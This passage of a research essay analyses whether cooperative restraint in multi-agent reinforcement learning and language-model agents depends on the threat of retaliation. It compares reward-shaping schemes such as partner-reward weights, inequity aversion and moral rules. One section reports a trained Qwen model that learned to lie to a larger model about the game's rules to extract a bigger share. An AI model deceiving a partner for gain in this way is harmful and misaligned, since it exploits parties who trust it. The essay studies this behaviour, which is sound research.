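Failed training runs may explain part of it. The researchers report that two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour. If that happened in this game, the cooperator would have ended with 68.3 in each of those two runs and about 114 on average in the other six. The spread of results across runs fits this reading. The six more successful agents would then have taken about 13 from a harmless partner to gain about 4.

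Those six would also have earned only about 119 each with copies of themselves, less than full cooperation would have brought. Perhaps they bid slightly too high with everyone. A partner that raises its own bids in return limits its losses, while an unconditional cooperator keeps losing. If so, the agents weren't singling out harmless partners, even though those partners did worst.

Another possibility is that graded bids make it easier to test whether a partner will retaliate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can test this only by defecting outright, but in a splitting game it can bid slightly more than its share and see what happens in the next round, losing little if the partner does respond. An agent that had learned to do this would gradually take more from partners that never retaliated. We can't tell from the published averages whether the agents' bids rose during a game.

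Trust-and-Split gives weaker evidence of exploitation. The cooperators in this game were language models trained on the sum of both players' rewards. A greedy player gained almost nothing by exploiting them, earning 50.6 compared with the 49.9 that two cooperators earned together. The Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9, less than they would have by cooperating fully, probably because they failed to coordinate with a partner that had learned to communicate separately. The cooperator lost about 13 per round as a result, so a harmless party can lose heavily even when no one gains.

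### Training against a partner that doesn't hit back

Piche and colleagues also trained a new Qwen model against a fixed player in Trust-and-Split, much as Lerer and Peysakhovich had done in Coins with far smaller agents. One fixed player was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than the Qwen model, set to use little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, so the coins were worth more to it, and the larger model accepted this and asked for less. The pattern was similar in a single run against another fixed model, GPT-5 nano.

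Against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the same kind of learner couldn't gain by being greedy, and it learned to cooperate.

GPT-OSS-120B could have refused to share with a player that lied to it, but what mattered for the learner was that in practice it didn't. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, a 2025 study of language models in morally framed social dilemmas, cites earlier findings that moral constraints can make a model more cooperative and also easier for selfish players to exploit. A model that cooperates no matter what others do to it is in the same position as the unconditional cooperators in simpler games.

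Each learner trained with only one partner, so these experiments show which behaviour a learner develops with each partner, but not how the learner that became cooperative would treat GPT-OSS-120B. Researchers could find out by swapping the partners after training. If the learner began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B at once, it would have learned to adjust its behaviour to how partners respond. If it stayed cooperative while its training was switched off but began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B once training resumed, its restraint would have lasted only because it had not yet trained with a partner it could exploit.

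The results for Advantage Alignment also suggest that living among such agents would give limited protection to those that pose no threat. Piche and colleagues show one of these agents punishing a greedy bid, then returning to cooperation when its partner does. A newcomer would lose as little by testing this kind of agent as by testing tit-for-tat. If those losses were small enough for it to test everyone, it would soon find the partners that never punish.

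### Taking away the power to refuse

All these games have many rounds, so a partner always has some chance to respond. Comparing two simple bargaining games avoids this complication. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the other refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse. The sum and the possible divisions are the same in both games, so any difference in the first player's offers shows how far its generosity depends on the threat of refusal.

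An even split in the ultimatum game tells us little by itself. Suppose that the sum is 10 and that the chance of acceptance rises steadily from zero for an offer of 0 to certainty for an offer of 5. A proposer that offers x, up to 5, can expect to keep

(10 − x) × x/5,

which is highest at x = 5. A purely selfish proposer would therefore offer half, and would offer nothing in the dictator game. If another proposer gave 5 in the first game and 2 in the second, 3 of the 5 would depend on the recipient's power to refuse.

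A language model may have learned both games by name, along with how people usually play them, so researchers would have to disguise them as Piche and colleagues disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model that gives generously without having trained on either game may also only be following habits it learned from text. To test restraint learned under threat, researchers would need to train the model on its own reward against recipients that refuse low offers, then tell it that the next recipient can't refuse. Telling it this rules out the possibility that it stays generous only because it can't distinguish the two kinds of recipient. The size of its first offer, made before it has received any reward for giving less, would show how much of its generosity remained.

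## Can training produce restraint that does not depend on retaliation?

A selfish proposer gives nothing in the dictator game because the recipient's loss doesn't affect its own reward. Designers can change this by including the recipient's gains and losses in what the proposer learns from. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on cooperation in social dilemmas, expresses most such schemes in one form, where the agent learns from a weighted sum of the environment's reward and a second reward that represents its motivation.

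Restraint learned under threat can disappear once the agent tries harming a partner that does not retaliate and finds that this increases its reward. An added reward can prevent this. Suppose the agent in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1, also receives 0.7 times its partner's payoff. Cooperating with an unconditional cooperator then brings 3 + 2.1 = 5.1 per round, while defecting brings 5. Defection remains slightly worse however often the agent tries it.

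### A weight on the partner's reward

Such a weight protects a partner only if it is large enough. Suppose an agent adds w times its partner's payoff to its own and plays a single round. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3w by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates if w is at least 2/3. Against a defector, it gets 5w by cooperating and 1 + w by defecting, so it cooperates if w is at least 1/4.

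An agent with a weight between 1/4 and 2/3 does the opposite of what a reciprocator does. It exploits cooperators and lets defectors exploit it. This happens because sparing a cooperator costs the agent 2 and gives the partner 3, while helping a defector costs only 1 and gives the partner 4. (Other payoffs can put the thresholds in a different order.)

Unlike the threat of retaliation, a weight on the partner's reward makes the size of the partner's loss matter. If defection took a cooperator's payoff from 3 to −1,000, a weight of about 0.002 would be enough to prevent it. But many versions use the average reward of all the other players, which dilutes harm to any one of them. In Coins, a thief gains 1 and the owner loses 2, so with one partner a weight of 1/2 is enough to prevent theft. With four other players, the same theft lowers their average by only 0.5, so the weight has to be 2.

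McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents a target for how reward should be divided. They took the idea from social value orientation, a term in psychology for how a person prefers to divide resources with others. The agent's reward becomes

r − w |θ* − θ|, where θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

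The target θ* is 0° for an agent that wants everything for itself, 45° for one that wants equal shares, and 90° for one that wants everything to go to others. In the one-round game, agents with targets of 45° and 90° both cooperate with a cooperator once w reaches about 2.55, with angles measured in radians. The 90° agent also cooperates with a defector once w reaches about 1.27, but the 45° agent never does.

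McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Cleanup or HarvestPatch in groups of five. HarvestPatch is a version of the orchard game in which a patch never recovers once an agent eats its last apple. Equality is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one agent gets everything.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: group return | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: group return | Cleanup: equality |
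|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The 45° populations did little better than the selfish ones. One likely reason is that the angle measures shares, not amounts, so an agent can meet this target equally well whether everyone earns a little or a lot. The researchers also chose the value of w that worked best for the 90° agents. Those agents earned much more as a group, but a few of them took most of the reward while the rest held back.

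The study's most direct measure of restraint is how often agents left the last apple in a patch uneaten. In one mixed population whose targets averaged 75°, agents with higher targets did this more often. Their abstention score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.0065 per degree, or about 0.1 over 15°. Players could also fine one another. McKee and colleagues drew the groups at random from one population, so differences in the threat of fines probably don't explain why some agents abstained more than others. The threat could still explain part of the restraint that all of them showed.

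### Aversion to being ahead or behind

An agent can also compare its reward with other players' rewards. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a formula from behavioural economics:

rᵢ − α/(N−1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

N is the number of players, and the sums run over everyone except agent i. The α term penalises being behind others, and the β term penalises being ahead. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare them to envy and guilt.

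In the one-round game, defecting against a cooperator puts the agent 5 points ahead and is worth 5 − 5β to it. Cooperating is worth 3, so the agent cooperates with a cooperator if β is at least 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects whatever α is, which prevents defectors from exploiting it.

This assumes that the agent knows what its partner will do. Suppose instead that it faces strangers and β is 0.5. With α = 0, it cooperates only if it expects at least 67 percent of them to cooperate. With α = 1, the threshold rises to 92 percent, because being exploited is now much worse. So an agent that dislikes falling behind may defect against a harmless stranger as a precaution.

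Players in a grid world receive rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Their strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. That β is far below 0.4, but the penalty applies at every step while the agent is ahead. If the totals faded by 5 percent per step, one apple that put an agent ahead of everyone would bring penalties totaling about 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the reward for the apple.

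In Cleanup, groups of five agents with an aversion to being ahead settled into having two members do most of the cleaning, and they earned much more than groups of selfish agents. The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty for being ahead. An immediate penalty has an advantage over retaliation, which often comes too late for the agent to connect it with the harm it caused.

But this aversion favors cooperation only when enough others already cooperate. In a simplified model of a large group, Hughes and colleagues compare each defector with the group's average. By their equations, cooperating is the better short-term choice only if the share of cooperators is above 1/β. With β = 2, more than half of the group would already have to be cooperating.

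In Harvest, which calls for leaving apples uneaten, aversion to being ahead helped only a little. Aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. The changed reward led that agent to fine players that overharvested, and the other four learned to hold back, so their restraint still depended on retaliation. The group also lost a great deal of reward to fines.

Neither part of the formula penalizes the agent for harming a party that is better off than the agent. In a two-player game with α = 5, the agent gains 5 by destroying an apple that a richer player would have eaten, even though the agent eats nothing itself.

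### Rules about actions

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learners on rewards based on different moral theories. One agent received the sum of both players' payoffs. Another received 1 − |own payoff − partner's payoff| / (own payoff + partner's payoff), which is highest when the two payoffs are equal. A third received 5 whenever it cooperated. The fourth was penalized for betrayal. It lost 5 if it defected on a partner that had cooperated in the previous round and received 0 otherwise.

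Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection. A player that defects on a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 1. If the partner repeats its last move, the four rewards are:

| Moral reward | Cooperate with a cooperator | Defect on a cooperator | Cooperate with a defector | Defect on a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of payoffs | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
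| Kindness | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Rule against betrayal | 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

All four rewards favour cooperating with a cooperator. The first and third also favour cooperating with a defector, while equality favours matching the partner's action. The agent with the rule is indifferent between cooperating with a defector and defecting, because Tennant and colleagues replaced the game's payoffs with the moral reward. If designers added the rule to the payoffs 3, 5, 0 and 1 instead, a penalty of 2 would be enough to protect cooperators, and the agent would still defect on defectors. Training with the same rule later made a small language model avoid defecting on cooperators.

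The rule protects only those who have cooperated. An inert bot has done nothing, the child in Daycare never does anything for its parent, and a buyer in a pricing game isn't a player, so it protects none of them. In a first meeting, there is no previous move to go by. Designers could count doing no harm as cooperation, but then they would have to say which actions are harmful. That is easy in a game with two actions, but in the orchard, picking an apple is harmless when the patch is full and ruinous when it is nearly bare.

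### Counting what others can still do afterwards

A party may be harmed long after the agent has finished and left. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, studied this case in a grid world where agents collect materials and use tools to build things. In their basic setting, the agent finishes its task alone and the others act only afterwards, following fixed policies. They can't retaliate, because the agent's task is over before they suffer from what it did. On the agent's last step, its reward is

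α₁r + γα₂ Σ P(V) V(s′).

V(s′) is the return that another party can expect from the state s′ that the agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability that V describes that party. The agent therefore doesn't need to know who will come next. The coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and everyone else's, respectively. In the experiments, changing them produced behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless.

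For example, the grid world has a single key to the factory. Suppose every step costs 1, returning the key takes the agent six extra steps, and finding it in its usual place saves the next user ten. With no discounting, the agent returns the key if α₂ is at least 0.6 times α₁. (The step counts are invented.)

This reward encourages the agent to help others as well as to avoid harming them. Another version replaces V(s′) with min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for lowering someone's prospects below their starting level but gains nothing for raising them above it. If each V describes a different party, the agent can't make up for harming one by helping another. Alamdari and colleagues note that it might still harm a party and then do just enough good to cancel the damage.

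A similar cut-off in the one-round game helps the agent treat harmless partners differently from harmful ones. The agent adds c times its partner's payoff to its own, but ignores anything the partner gets above 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Against a cooperator, the agent's total is 3 + c if it cooperates and 5 if it defects, so it cooperates if c is at least 2. Against a defector, its total is c if it cooperates and 1 + c if it defects, so it always defects. This result depends on the cut-off, because with a cut-off of 3 the agent would cooperate with a defector once c reached 1/2.

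The agent may exploit a loophole by never finishing. If those who come afterwards will do badly however it leaves things, it can put off the penalty by carrying on. Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal agent does finish if it doesn't discount future rewards, every step reduces its total reward, and it can finish from every situation.

### How large a temptation each reward can withstand

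To produce restraint, each of these additions must outweigh the reward for doing harm. The next table shows how large each must be in the one-round game when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is 5 and when it is 9.

| Addition to the agent's own payoff | Spares a cooperator | Spares a cooperator when the temptation is 9 | Cooperates with a defector when the temptation is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
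| w × partner's payoff | w ≥ 2/3 | w ≥ 2 | w ≥ 1/4 |
| −β × own lead | β ≥ 0.4 | β ≥ 0.67 | Never |
| −ξ for defecting on a cooperator | ξ ≥ 2 | ξ ≥ 6 | Never |
| c × partner's payoff, counted up to 1 | c ≥ 2 | c ≥ 6 | Never |

For three of the four, a large enough temptation overcomes any fixed setting. Aversion to being ahead is the exception, because a bigger gain also means a bigger lead. With β of 1 or more, no temptation in this game is large enough to overcome it. Temptation also has no effect on Tennant and colleagues' rule agents, since they never receive the game's payoffs.

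*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) proposes evaluating artificial moral cognition by testing whether an agent's behaviour stays the same when it must give up more reward. An agent with w = 0.7 would spare every cooperator at a temptation of 5 and none at 9, so a test that used only the smaller temptation would overstate the agent's restraint.

### Estimating how others are doing

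Most of these rewards require information that agents seldom have outside a simulation. Hughes and colleagues' agents saw every player's running total, and Alamdari and colleagues' agent started with a distribution over other parties' prospects. The rule against betrayal requires less information because the agent only has to see what its partner did and know whether that counts as cooperation.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent estimate the others' rewards from its own experience. The agent learns to predict its own reward from its observation, its action and its next observation, then applies the same model to other players. If eating an apple has earned it a reward of 1, it predicts that another player who eats an apple also gets 1. The researchers fed these estimates into existing formulas, such as inequity aversion or a weight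 on the others' average reward. They either added the result to the agent's reward or used it to adjust how strongly training reinforced each action.

In the game Escape Room, three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other two can leave and earn 10 each, which makes the highest possible total reward 17. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing, while two versions of the new agents reached 17 without access to other agents' rewards.

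In Commons Harvest, agents that estimated the others' rewards and gave weight to their average achieved twice the group return of ordinary learners. On average, they ate apples four times as late in the episode. Agents that saw the true rewards achieved an even higher group return, but almost all of the extra went to one agent. When agents with inequity aversion saw the true rewards, they harvested almost nothing or fired at one another, and the group's return fell to −1,935.

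Inequity aversion did better in Clean Up, but only after Mohamed and colleagues added a forecast of what each player would soon earn. Without the forecast, a player that has just cleaned the river looks poorer than one that has just eaten, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. With the forecast and estimated rewards, each of the five agents did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. The most productive group, which saw true rewards, collected 1,530 apples, but its two poorest members did 96 percent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing.

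When each agent could see only part of the map, the forecast was wrong about who was ahead, which caused cooperation among the inequity-averse agents to collapse. Agents that used a weight on the others' average to adjust their training kept cooperating.

Estimating rewards this way assumes that other parties gain and lose from the same things as the agent. Mohamed and colleagues say the method can't handle agents whose rewards come from different events. A parent in Daycare gets the same reward from every fruit, so it could never learn from its own experience that the child can eat only one kind. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) also projects an agent's rewards onto others. It doesn't assume that they learn or are computer programs, so in principle it could cover bystanders, but it still relies on them gaining and losing from much the same things as the agent.

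### Does caring about others invite exploitation?

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents with an aversion to being ahead are "quite exploitable", because cooperation required everyone in the group to have that aversion. Zhao and colleagues, who developed proximal LOLA, object to changing an agent's objective because it can lead to unconditional cooperation, and they left the agents of Hughes and McKee out of their comparisons for this reason. They call unconditional cooperation "usually a *dominated strategy*", meaning that some other strategy does at least as well whatever the partner does, and sometimes better. They add that unconditional cooperation, unlike reciprocity, does not encourage selfish learners to cooperate.

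An agent with w = 0.7 does fare badly against defectors. It earns 0 from a defector when it could have earned 1 by defecting, and the defector gets 5. It cooperates whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner that is still learning will learn to defect against it.

An agent can avoid exploiting unconditional cooperators and still retaliate against defectors. One that always returns cooperation and never forgives defection does both, and its reciprocity, in Wolfe and Plotkin's terms, is 1, the highest possible. In Coins, amTFT also spared cooperators and punished defectors.

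Du and colleagues describe a similar goal, that agents meeting strangers should cooperate with like-minded partners and resist exploitation by others. Caring about others and retaliating can also develop together. Guo and colleagues report that, in a 2020 study, Baker gave agents random and uncertain degrees of concern for one another, and the agents learned to reciprocate.

An agent that spares harmless partners still gives up the gain from exploiting them. In a single round, defecting gives it a higher payoff than cooperating, whether or not the partner cooperates. But sparing harmless partners doesn't reward anyone for harming the agent. Whether the gain is worth giving up depends on how much the designers care about the partner, which a comparison of the agent's own payoffs leaves out.

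Designers could get both kinds of behaviour from a simple weight by making it conditional. The agent would give its partner's payoff a weight of at least 2/3, but drop the weight to zero for a while after the partner did harm. A defector could then exploit the agent once before the weight dropped. The condition has to be that the partner has done no harm, because requiring cooperation would again leave out inert parties. The agent would also have to recognise harm reliably, since a mistake could remove a harmless partner's protection.

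### Tests with partners that could not retaliate

Hughes and colleagues built three small games that come close to testing this. Two players are in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

- In the Dictate game, all the apples start in the left room, and the left player can send those it hasn't eaten to the right room.
- In the Give game, the left player has twice as many apples as the right one, and can add apples to the right room without losing any.
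- In the Take game, the left player again has twice as many, and the right player can remove all the apples remaining in the left room without getting any.

In each game only one player has a working button, so the other can't respond. Selfish agents didn't press theirs in any of the games. Agents with an aversion to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in Dictate and Give. In Dictate, pressing it could only reduce how many apples they ate, so neither a threat nor the hope of a return favour can explain why they did it.

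In Take, agents with an aversion to being behind pressed the button, destroying the apples of a richer player that couldn't retaliate. The changed reward made these agents more dangerous to a defenceless player than selfish agents, which had nothing to gain by pressing. But none of the three games offers an agent extra apples for harming the other player, so they show generosity and spite but not whether an agent would refrain from taking another player's apples for itself.

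Tennant and colleagues did include that temptation. They trained each type of agent against several fixed players, including one that always cooperates. A selfish learner earns 4 instead of 3 by defecting on this player. An agent with the rule against betrayal receives a penalty of 5 each time it defects after the first round, so it has a reason to hold back even though its partner never retaliates.

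In Escape Room, the agents that leave through the door have no way to punish those that don't pull the lever. The new agents pulled it anyway, and the same ones lost reward by doing so in every episode. This is help rather than restraint, but it did not depend on retaliation or on being helped in return. When Mohamed and colleagues added a record of how well each agent had done in past episodes, the agents shared the loss more evenly, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total.

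Melting Pot's prosocial agents also met bots that never retaliate, but the published returns combine results for those bots with results for the others. In the larger games of Hughes and McKee, any player could fine any other throughout, so those experiments show that the added rewards changed agents' behavior, but not how much restraint would have remained without the fines.
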